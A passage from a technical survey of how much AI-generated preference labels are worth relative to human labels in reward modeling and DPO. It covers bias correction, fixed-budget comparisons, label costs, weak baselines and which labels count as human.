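These gains apply to a single average, but a reward model must rank the answers to every prompt. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, people do not care about length, and the longer answer comes first in half the pairs. The judge then picks the first answer 50% of the time, just as people do. The correction to the average is zero, but the judge's labels are no better than coin tosses. Correcting a reward model takes more human labels than measuring one overall bias, because the labels must show which kinds of pairs the judge gets wrong.

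PPI can also understate what AI labels contribute, because it requires an unbiased estimate. With 500 human labels and r = 0.7, a developer using PPI gets an effective sample size below 1,000. In the power-law example, a million uncorrected AI labels were worth 4,860 human ones, so that developer would do better with the biased labels, but a developer with 50,000 human labels would not. The saving in reward modeling can therefore be larger or smaller than PPI's limit of about two.

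A developer also can't safely skip the human labels and remove a known bias by hand. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that removing the judge's preference for length made its selections worse on two datasets where the reference rankings also favored longer answers.

### A framework for biased AI feedback

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to a training loss. Their first method, debiased DPO, modifies DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. The judge labels both the large AI-labeled set and the small human-labeled set, and training minimizes

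corrected loss = average loss on AI-labeled pairs − weighted average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on human-labeled pairs

Where the judge and the human agree, the two losses in parentheses cancel, so only disagreements change the result. The weights correct for the two sets of answers coming from different language models. Each weight is a ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the answers, so it equals one if the same model wrote both sets.

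With the logistic loss, the difference in parentheses is proportional to the score gap between the two answers, so each disagreement keeps pushing the scores apart with the same force, however far apart they already are. A large enough network could lower the loss indefinitely by memorizing those pairs. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, but in practice training has to stop early.

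The guarantee for debiased DPO rests on four assumptions:

- The model can represent the true human reward.
- The weights and the starting model's probabilities stay away from zero.
- The set of possible models has limited complexity, v.
- The judge's label differs from the human's with a probability of order ν.

Apart from constants, the trained model's reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

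√(v/N) + √(v·ν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

With human labels alone, the corresponding term would be √(v/n), so in the bound, n human labels count as n/ν, or four times as many at a disagreement rate of 25%. This ratio is not a reliable exchange rate, because the bound leaves out constants that matter. For a simple average, the same full correction gains nothing at 25%. Since people disagree with one another, ν also cannot approach zero, even for a perfect judge.

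Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's. They prove that this estimate has the lowest possible variance when AI labels far outnumber human ones. But the proof requires the AI judge's preference probabilities to converge on the human ones, so it doesn't cover a judge whose bias stays fixed.

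In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 40% of a dataset's labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. The table shows win rates for ordinary training on this mixture, the corrected method, and training on all the true labels. In the last two rows, the labels come from a real AI judge instead of random flips, and a different language model supplies the "human" labels.

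| Test | Plain mixture | Corrected | All true labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen3-30B as judge (DIPO) | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 21% |

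The errors in the first three rows are random flips, which add noise but not bias. By the noise formula, a label with a 40% chance of being flipped is worth 0.04 clean labels. Out of every 100 pairs, the 20 human labels count in full, and the 80 AI labels add the equivalent of only about three more. Mixing them all with equal weight gives the information of about 13 clean labels, which is less than the 20 human labels give on their own. Xia and colleagues did not test training on the human labels alone, so these results don't establish that the AI labels helped.

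The last two rows are closer to practice, and the correction closed less of the gap in them. A variant of DIPO that gave the human labels extra weight closed 71% of the gap in the summary test. In both rows, the model that supplied the "human" labels also judged the final answers. These experiments are good evidence that a correction beats naive mixing, but they do not measure how many human labels it saves.

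### The case for near-parity

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) is the best-known evidence that AI labels can replace human ones outright. Lee and colleagues took three datasets of human comparisons and had PaLM 2 Large, then a strong model, relabel all the training pairs. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller language model with reinforcement learning. Human raters ranked the resulting models' responses to about 2,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt.

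| Task | Final model, human labels | Final model, AI labels | Reward-model accuracy, human labels | Reward-model accuracy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (win rate) | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue (win rate) | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue (share harmless) | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The win rates compare each trained model with the starting model, before reinforcement learning. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the AI-label model to the human-label model 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Longer answers explained part of both models' lead over the starting model, but the two were still about equal after adjusting for length. On harmlessness, the AI-label model did better by a statistically significant margin. Even when the AI judge was as small as the model being trained, the trained model's summaries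 beat the starting model's 68% of the time.

Banerjee and colleagues found an even larger advantage for AI data in summarization. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers, then trained them with DPO. Roughly 5,000 AI-labeled pairs produced most of the available improvement, and none of the three models did as well with 10,000 human-labeled pairs. But a language model also wrote the summaries in the AI-labeled set, and the models learned to imitate them, so the result compares two datasets rather than two sets of labels for the same pairs. An AI judge also decided the win rates.

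The best argument for near-parity today may be that judges have improved. PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78.0% of confident summary pairs, compared with 73.8% for the middle-sized PaLM 2 and 62.7% for the smallest. The cap rises steeply near the top of the human curve, so a few more points of agreement could raise it from thousands of labels to a number no developer would reach.

### The case against near-parity

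The accuracy results in the table for *RLAIF vs. RLHF* lead to a different conclusion than the win rates. On summaries, accuracy was 5.1 points lower with AI labels than with human labels. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.1 points per doubling of the number of human labels on comparisons from the same source, so 5.1 points is about 4.6 doublings. By that estimate, AI labels on the full dataset of 92,000 comparisons were worth about 3,700 human labels, or 0.04 human labels each. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since learning curves are usually steeper at small label counts.

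Win rates can be equal even when an AI label is worth this little, because reinforcement learning often gains little from a more accurate reward model once the model is moderately good. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because the test labels came from the same annotators as the human training labels. Lee and colleagues also compared two sets of judging instructions. The simpler set gave the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with the detailed set 59% of the time. AI labels can evidently carry useful information that held-out accuracy doesn't measure.

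The learning curves support the idea of a cap. With AI labels, the reward model reached about 60% accuracy after 128 pairs and nearly its final accuracy after 5,000, then stopped improving. With human labels, it kept improving slowly. Banerjee and colleagues saw a similar pattern on helpfulness, where most of the benefit of AI-labeled data came early and adding more, up to about 98,000 pairs, then made little difference or did harm. For two of the three models, 10,000 human-labeled pairs beat the best result from AI-labeled data.

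*Skywork-Reward-V2* measures how much AI judgments add to a dataset that people have already checked. The researchers started with a reward model trained on a filtered seed set, then added pairs approved by different labelers. Pairs approved by an ensemble of language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while pairs approved by people raised it by 2.3 points. When the language models first saw similar pairs with human labels as examples, the pairs they approved raised the score by 0.9 points more than those they approved without examples.

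A second experiment shows how much the value of a human label can vary with the help annotators have. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. An AI label worth one quick human judgment may therefore be worth much less than one careful judgment. The careful judgments also relied partly on AI, so they are not purely human labels.

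The final dataset nevertheless depended mostly on automatic curation. The pipeline used human annotators for eight rounds, reaching about a million pairs, then ran without them and brought the total to 26 million. In tests on an earlier version with 16 million pairs, this automatic stage produced the largest gains, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the seed model. The human labels served as examples for the judges and as training data for a reward model that filtered pairs. Because they influenced millions of AI decisions in this way, dividing the total by the number of human labels would not measure how much a human label or an AI label is worth.

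Simply pooling human and AI labels has mostly failed to improve on human labels alone. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting summaries had a win rate of 71%, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. Banerjee and colleagues added between 6,700 and 33,500 AI-labeled summary pairs to just under 10,000 human-labeled ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human labels alone and 72% for the best AI-only run.

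Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, had more success by learning a separate weight for each training pair. They used votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and preference labels from Gemini 3 Flash. Their method estimates how a small change in each pair's weight would affect the trained reward model's loss on a trusted target set, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A mixture of human and AI labels with learned weights beat both human labels alone and the same mixture with equal weights. The target sets contained 3,000 to 6,796 trusted comparisons, which should be included when counting the labels used. The learned weights are also specific to the target.

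## Comparing methods at a fixed label budget

Measuring how many human labels an AI label is worth takes many training runs, and most papers on saving labels use a simpler method. They give every method being compared the same number of human labels and compare the scores. This fixed-budget design shows which method does best at that budget. The result may not hold at another budget, and it also depends on what the budget covers.

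### What one budget shows

A fixed-budget comparison measures the difference between two methods' scores, M₁(n) − M₂(n), at a single label count n. It needs one training run per method and no fitted curve. A developer who has already collected n labels and can't afford more learns which method to use. But the difference is in units of score, so it doesn't measure how many labels a method saves.

All the methods should get the same labels, not just the same number, because some subsets are more useful for training than others. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment with three random draws of 2,000 labels, and their method's length-corrected win rate ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%.

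The ranking of two methods can reverse between label budgets because learning curves cross, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. In the paper on Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter medical model on comparisons of medical answers. With 1,093 labels, DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 8.7%, against 6.0% for the self-training method SSRM. With 10,935 labels, SSRM had the higher rate, 13.1% against 11.2%.

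Such crossings also occur in other areas of machine learning. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that the image classifier DenseNet121 scored significantly higher than MobileNetV2 with 24 training examples and significantly lower with 240. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested a common shortcut for choosing an algorithm, which is to train all the candidates on a little data, drop the worst and continue with more data. The shortcut nearly always found the best algorithm or the runner-up when the candidates' learning curves rarely crossed, but less often when they crossed frequently. The *LCDB 1.1* experiments show that the problem is real, but they used tabular data rather than text, so they don't show how common it is for reward models.

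### What "the same budget" can mean

Most papers equalize only the number of human labels. A method can then use a million AI labels, ten rounds of training and a large pool of extra text, and still count as having the same label budget as a baseline that uses none of these. This is reasonable if human labels are the only scarce resource, for example when only a few specialists can judge the answers.

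A developer with a fixed sum of money would want to equalize total spending instead:

total cost = (human price × human labels) + (AI price × AI labels) + cost of computing

The label budget includes any human labels used for validation and tuning, and some human labels can cost more than others. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed annotation budget between correct answers written by people and human preferences over AI outputs.

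A comparison at a fixed label budget also needs to match compute and access to unlabeled data. If one method trains on 20,000 extra answers that the baseline never sees, a difference in score may come from the answers rather than the method.

Published prices for the first two terms vary widely:

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labeled pair | $0.10–$0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Human-labeled pair | $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues |
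| Expert-labeled example | $10–$30 | Lee and colleagues |
| AI-labeled pair, helpfulness | $0.0102 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| AI-labeled pair, summaries | $0.0194 | Banerjee and colleagues |

The highest human price is 300 times the lowest, partly because annotation times differ. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, while Lee and colleagues assume 5 to 10 minutes of expert work. The $1.30 figure is also an estimate. Banerjee and colleagues divided the reported crowdworker cost of an earlier dataset, at least $60,000, by its size.

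The AI prices use July 2026 commercial rates for two open models, one that writes the prompts and answers and one that judges them. Judging accounts for nearly 99% of the helpfulness price, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair and wrote about 390 tokens each time. A single vote would have cost about $0.0003. Since 92% of votes matched the majority on their pair, fewer votes would probably have produced nearly the same labels for much less money.

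AI labels can still be expensive in total. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which cost at most $350,000 at the paper's prices. If each of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset had also needed an AI label at $0.0102, those labels would have cost about $265,000.

Computing is usually the smallest cost of a single training run. SSPO needed about 11 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model with 611 labels. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that costs as much as eight or nine human labels at $1.30 each. Finding a good method costs far more. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours for all their experiments. At the same price per GPU-hour, that would pay for more than 7,000 human labels.

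### Equal spending on human and AI data

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI data at equal cost, with budgets of $100 to $1,000. On helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human-labeled pairs or about 9,800 AI-labeled ones. AI data matched or beat every human dataset at every budget up to $1,000, for all three language models. An extra test of human data alone used 10,000 labeled pairs, which cost $13,000 and beat AI data for two of the three models.

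On summaries, training on a small set of human labels could be worse than no training. The table shows how often a judge preferred Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries to reference summaries after training on human-labeled pairs.

| Human-labeled pairs | Cost at $1.30 each | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
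| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Human labels would appear harmful in a comparison at $300 and very helpful in one at $13,000. Training on AI data raised the same model above 53% for a few hundred dollars. The other two models could barely summarize before training, and they did not get worse at small budgets. Banerjee and colleagues therefore suspect that a small training set damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data.

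The assumed price of human labels matters more than the paper's own check suggests. The researchers recomputed their curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern each time. But at $0.10 per pair, the lowest price in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 10,000 human-labeled pairs would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000. Human data would then do better on helpfulness at a budget of $1,000 for two of the three models. It is unclear whether anyone could buy labels of that quality for $0.10, since the best human dataset came from annotators who followed detailed guidelines.

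Equal spending also skews mixtures toward AI labels. For helpfulness, splitting $13,000 evenly would buy 5,000 human-labeled pairs and about 637,000 AI-labeled ones. Even if 99% of the money went to human labels, AI-labeled pairs would slightly outnumber human-labeled ones.

### Spread Preference Annotation

Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), the method of Kim and colleagues, is self-training without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that a language model trained with DPO contains an implied reward:

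implied reward = β × log(probability of the answer under the trained model / its probability under the starting model)

β is a constant, and a further term that depends only on the prompt cancels when one compares two answers. The implied reward is high for answers that training has made more likely. SPA uses it to label new pairs:

1. Train the language model with DPO on a small set of labeled comparisons.
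2. Have the model write two answers to each of several thousand new prompts.
3. Label the answer with the higher implied reward as the better one.
4. Train on these pseudo-labels with DPO, giving softer labels to the 10% of pairs on which the model is least confident. Then return to step 2 with new prompts.

The experiments used about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose labels the researchers treated as human although an AI judge wrote them. SPA used 2,000 of these labels (3.3%) and three rounds of training on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. It raised a Mistral-7B model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 to 15.4%. DPO with the same 2,000 labels reached 9.0%, and Zephyr, which was built on the same base model and trained on all the labels, reached 11.8%.

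Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels, with two rounds of self-training instead of three:

| Share of labels used | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, length-corrected win rate | 7.9% | 7.7% | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| SPA, length-corrected win rate | 10.4% | 12.4% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| DPO, raw win rate | 5.5% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| SPA, raw win rate | 11.3% | 13.7% | 19.9% | 23.8% |

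SPA performed best at every label budget, and its lead grew as the number of labels increased. The lead was much smaller for models that had more general training beforehand. With 3.3% of the labels, SPA's length-corrected win rate was about one percentage point above DPO's for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. SPA also used more computation. With 2,000 labels, DPO processed 6,000 pairs over three passes, while the full version of SPA processed another 58,000 pairs and had to generate all the answers in them first.

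### Charging for the AI labels

SPA's pseudo-labels are nearly free because the model produces them from its own probabilities. Suppose instead that a developer paid an outside judge $0.0194 per label, the cost Banerjee and colleagues calculated for summaries, and could buy human labels for $0.10 each. SPA with 0.8% of the labels uses about 480 human labels and, over two rounds, 28,000 AI labels.

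| Method | Human labels | AI labels | Total cost | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 0.8% | 480 ($48) | none | $48 | 7.9% |
| SPA, 0.8% | 480 ($48) | 28,000 ($543) | $591 | 10.4% |
| DPO, 10% | 6,000 ($600) | none | $600 | 11.4% |

SPA beats DPO by 2.5 points when both use the same number of human labels. But SPA also uses $543 worth of AI labels, and that money would pay for about 5,400 more human labels, so DPO beats SPA by one point when both spend almost the same amount.

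This reversal holds only at some prices. At $0.70 per human label, the money spent on SPA would buy about 1,260 labels for DPO, or 2.1% of the dataset, and SPA would win. At the helpfulness price of $0.0102 per AI label and $0.10 per human label, the two methods would be nearly tied. SPA also keeps its lead in raw win rate at these prices, 11.3% against 9.3%. A one-point difference is also smaller than the variation between random draws of labels, which gave SPA a standard deviation of about 1.4 points with 3.3% of the dataset labeled. The price of AI labels can therefore decide a close comparison, but this example doesn't show that DPO is the better purchase.

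### Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization

SSPO gets its extra data from existing unpaired answers instead of new pairs. Many datasets contain only one good-quality answer per prompt. SSPO scores each of these answers by the average log-probability of its tokens under the current model. It then looks for the threshold that best separates the scores of winning and losing answers in the labeled pairs. It pseudo-labels unpaired answers above the threshold as winners and those below it as losers. Training raises the probability of the winners and lowers that of the losers. It begins with the labeled pairs alone and gradually gives more weight to the unpaired answers.

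Lee and colleagues used 1% or 10% of the labeled pairs in UltraFeedback (611 or 6,113 pairs) and 20,786 unpaired answers from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SimPO is a variant of DPO, and KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad.

| Method | Mistral-7B, 1% | Mistral-7B, 10% | Llama3-8B, 1% | Llama3-8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
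| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

On Mistral-7B, SSPO with 1% of the labels scored well above the 19.1% that SPA, the best baseline, reached with 10%. DPO's score changes little as labels are added, so beating its score at 10% of the labels is not a demanding test. In a later, harder comparison, SPA reached 26.2% with all 61,135 labels, still slightly below SSPO with 611.

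SSPO did not keep this advantage on Llama3-8B with 1% of the labels, where it scored 14.8%, less than KTO (16.7%) or SSRM (15.1%) with 10%. SSRM with 1% also scored 0.1 points higher than SSPO, although another table in the paper lists SSPO's score as 15.0%, which would put SSPO ahead. With 10% of the labels each, SSPO led SSRM by 5.6 points.

Most of the baselines were not trained on the 20,786 unpaired answers. To test how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues added the answers to DPO by simply training the model to imitate all of them as well. On Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's AlpacaEval win rate from 17.0% to 26.5% with 1% of the labels, and from 18.0% to 29.5% with 10%. SSPO was only 0.2 and 0.5 points higher. AlpacaEval has 805 test prompts, so a win rate near 27% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and neither lead is distinguishable from zero. SSPO's leads were slightly larger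 by raw win rate, at 1.1 and 1.2 points.

Nearly all of SSPO's 9.7-point advantage over DPO at 611 labels therefore came from access to the extra answers. The pseudo-labels that distinguish SSPO as a method added little.

### Win rate and reward-model accuracy

Imitating good answers could raise DPO's score so much because DPO, like SPA and SSPO, trains the language model itself, and a model that writes better can get a higher win rate even if it has learned nothing new about which of two answers people prefer. Reward-model accuracy measures only the ability to choose between answers. One could measure this accuracy for a DPO-trained model by checking whether its implied reward ranks held-out pairs correctly, but the main results for SPA and SSPO are win rates.

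Lee and colleagues measured accuracy in a toy experiment, where the rule was to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest. Each version of SSPO had 1,000 unpaired examples in addition to the labeled pairs.

| Labeled pairs | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.3% | 77.7% | 84.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| SSPO | 84.1% | 87.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

With 10 labeled pairs, SSPO performed almost as well as DPO with 100, reducing the labels needed by a factor of nearly 10. With 100 pairs, the factor was about 6.5, estimated by logarithmic interpolation, and with 1,000 pairs SSPO saved no labels. The preference rule is far simpler than human taste, but the experiment shows that a large lead at one label budget can disappear at another.

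### Choosing which pairs people label

Another way to use a fixed number of human labels is to have people label some pairs in a dataset and an AI label the rest. The comparison is then between rules for choosing which pairs people label, and the natural baseline is to choose the same number at random. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) combines selected human labels with AI labels in this way, and two other papers report how much it helps to choose the pairs well.

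In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the labels. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. People relabeled pairs from the region where it agreed weakly or disagreed, because labels there were more likely to be wrong. The researchers trained the next reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that looked most reliable.

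On HH-RLHF, human labels on 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs added about one point. On Reddit summaries, 7% of the human labels raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Accuracy near 90% is far above the 72% in Anthropic's fit for a large model on its helpfulness data. The labels treated as human here were therefore probably much more consistent than the original annotations.

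Choosing good pairs for humans to label was not enough by itself. With five rounds of relabeling on HH-RLHF, the full method reached 87.7%. Without repeating the human labels and filtering the AI labels, it reached 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels at all (75.7%). A random baseline would need the same repetition and filtering to show how much the choice of pairs contributes.

The gains were smaller in the language models that Xu and colleagues trained on the relabeled HH-RLHF data. The models' win rates against the starting model were 49.2% with AI labels only, 52.5% with some human labels added at random, 58.1% with targeted human labels added, and 55.7% with human labels throughout. Xu and colleagues think the targeted version did better than the fully human one because their filtering removed noisy labels.

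Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, route pairs by an estimate of how wrong the AI label is. A small model gives a probability p that a particular person prefers the first answer, and three larger models give an average probability μ. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If p is 0.9 and the larger models agree (μ = 0.9), the expected error is 0.09. If μ is 0.3, the expected error is 0.57, so a human label would help much more. Collecting human labels only for pairs the small model is unsure about would treat the two cases alike. The method also prioritizes people whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly, and any group the developer wants to favor.

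With human labels on 20% of the pairs, the trained language models closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on all the true labels. The score measured how well each model predicted people's preferences, which is closer to reward-model accuracy than to win rate, but simulated users supplied those "human" preferences. The routing rule also needs three larger models to judge every pair before any are chosen for human labeling, so a comparison at equal cost would have to include the cost of those judgments.

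## The baseline and the labels treated as human truth

Every reported saving depends on the supervised baseline and the full-label reference. Researchers train both models themselves, and a careless training run for either changes the result. They also decide which labels to treat as human, and in several well-known experiments those labels came from a language model or a reward model.

### How a weak baseline inflates the saving

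Suppose a new method reaches 69.6% accuracy with 4,000 labels, and ordinary training follows the earlier power-law curve (c = 0.25, a = 0.8, b = 0.3). Ordinary training needs 8,000 labels for the same accuracy, so the saving factor is 2. If careless training lowers the baseline's accuracy by one percentage point at every label count, the baseline needs nearly 16,000 labels and the factor rises to 4, even though the new method hasn't changed. If it lowers accuracy by two points, the baseline needs about 37,000 labels and the factor is 9.

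Most of this carelessness concerns hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Settings that suit the full dataset can be wrong for a small subset. This lowers the supervised baseline but not the full-label reference, which also inflates the gap recovered. In the earlier example, better settings that raised the baseline from 70% to 71% would reduce the gap recovered from two-thirds to one-half.

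### Lessons from image classification

Researchers in image classification had this problem years earlier. Their semi-supervised methods, which include pseudo-labeling, train on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) rebuilt several of these methods with the same network architecture. They tuned each method's hyperparameters automatically over 1,000 trials, and did the same for a baseline trained only on the labeled images.

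One of the methods, the Π-model, trains the network to give stable outputs on unlabeled images despite random noise. Laine and Aila reported in 2017 that, with 4,000 labels, it cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the rebuilt version, the error fell from 20.26% to 16.37%. The improvement shrank from 22 points to 4, mostly because the baseline was better.

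| Training on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels | Unlabeled images used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network, tuned | no | 20.26% |
| Shared network, pseudo-labeling | yes | 17.78% |
| Shared network, Π-model | yes | 16.37% |
| Larger network, stronger safeguards against overfitting | no | 13.4% |
| Shared network, best semi-supervised method | yes | 13.13% |
| Shared network, pretrained on other labeled images | no | 12.09% |

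Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to compare the larger network with methods that ran on a smaller one. They included it to show how well a network can do with labels alone. The last row is closer to reward modeling, where nearly every network starts out pretrained. Pretraining on other images helped more on CIFAR-10 than any use of unlabeled data. It gave no convincing benefit on a dataset of house numbers, which look little like the pretraining images.

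*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with large pretrained vision networks. Across 12 settings with few labels per class, fine-tuning on the labeled images alone often matched four semi-supervised methods. Unlabeled images can still be useful to a pretrained network. The researchers also fine-tuned several different networks, combined their predictions on the unlabeled images into pseudo-labels and trained on those, which beat the existing methods on most tasks.

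### What the baseline should share with the method

The most basic requirement is that the baseline and the method start from the same pretrained model. If the method starts from a stronger one, its measured savings will include the benefit of labels that the model's developers used, or of knowledge learned without labels.

The baseline also needs as much tuning as the methods it is compared with. Oliver and colleagues gave each method the same number of tuning trials. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) instead gave each method the same number of hours on the same hardware, because some methods take much longer per trial than others.

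In its third round, the SSRM model was trained for one pass through about 352,000 pairs, while its supervised baseline was trained for one pass through 43,750, so the SSRM model received about eight times as many updates. More passes might not have helped the baseline, since reward models overfit easily, but a fair comparison would try several numbers of passes and keep the best.

The baseline can often use the unlabeled text too, for example by imitating good answers. In the SSPO experiments, that alone closed nearly all of DPO's gap. The unlabeled data should also be realistic. Experimenters usually hide the labels of a finished dataset, so their unlabeled pairs come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. When Oliver and colleagues drew the unlabeled images from other classes, some methods did worse than the baseline that ignored those images, though the researchers didn't retune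 the methods for this test.

### Validation labels that nobody counts

Tuning requires labeled examples outside the training set, and papers often leave these out of the label count. Many studies of the house-number dataset trained on 1,000 labels but tuned on a validation set of 7,325. The full training set has about 73,000 labels, so these studies appear to reduce the number of labels by a factor of 73. Counting the validation labels lowers that factor to about 9. In practice, anyone who had those validation labels would train on most of them.

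A realistically small validation set makes tuning much less reliable. Oliver and colleagues use a conservative bound to estimate that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples. They could tell the methods apart to some extent with a validation set as large as the training set, but not with one a tenth that size.

Huang and colleagues are more optimistic about tuning. With validation sets no larger than their training sets, they found it workable and often necessary on four medical image datasets. One task had 400 training labels and 400 validation labels, so its true label budget was 800. They also point out that Oliver and colleagues' own main experiments used the oversized validation sets. A later benchmark used 23,640 labeled images for tuning but only 80 or 400 for training.

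The most direct test comes from *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which studied weak supervision on language tasks. In weak supervision, keyword rules or similar cheap sources label the training data. Published methods for handling the errors in these labels also used a clean, human-labeled validation set. On eight datasets, training directly on that validation set beat the published methods in almost every case. Ten clean examples per class were often enough to beat them, but with fewer than five, one of the best published methods still did better. Without any clean validation labels, the published methods did about as well as the cheap labels themselves, or worse.

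AI labels are a form of weak supervision, so reward-model papers could run the same test. If researchers used 3,000 human comparisons to choose a judge's instructions or a confidence threshold, they should also report a baseline trained on those comparisons.

### Who wrote the "human" labels

The labels in HH-RLHF came from people, but roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic assessed the workers mainly on the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by how well their choices agreed with other people's. The Reddit summary comparisons also came from human labelers. Stiennon and colleagues report that these labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time on the training data.

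The labels in *UltraFeedback* came from an AI rather than from people, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) state. They drew four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores yielded about 340,000 comparisons. The confusion began when others used the dataset to measure savings in human labels. SPA and SSPO took their labels from it, and He and colleagues took some of theirs.

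UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so any saving measured on it is a saving in GPT-4 labels. At about one cent per pair, the price Banerjee and colleagues calculated for AI labels, all 61,135 labels in the SSPO experiments would cost around $600. The result applies to human labels only if people's preferences are about as hard to learn as GPT-4's. They may be harder, because labels from different people are less consistent than labels from a single judge.

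Cui and colleagues' own tests give some idea of the difference. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of their 13-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons.

| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback only | UltraFeedback plus other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% |

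Adding the training portions of the first three datasets raised accuracy on their tests by 4 to 7 points but made no difference on WebGPT, which neither version had trained on. Part of the benefit of human labels is therefore specific to one dataset's annotators and tasks, and GPT-4's labels can't provide it.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

Cost is the most common reason. Cui and colleagues wanted a dataset larger and more varied than human annotators could produce on an academic budget, and they expected AI labels to improve as language models did.

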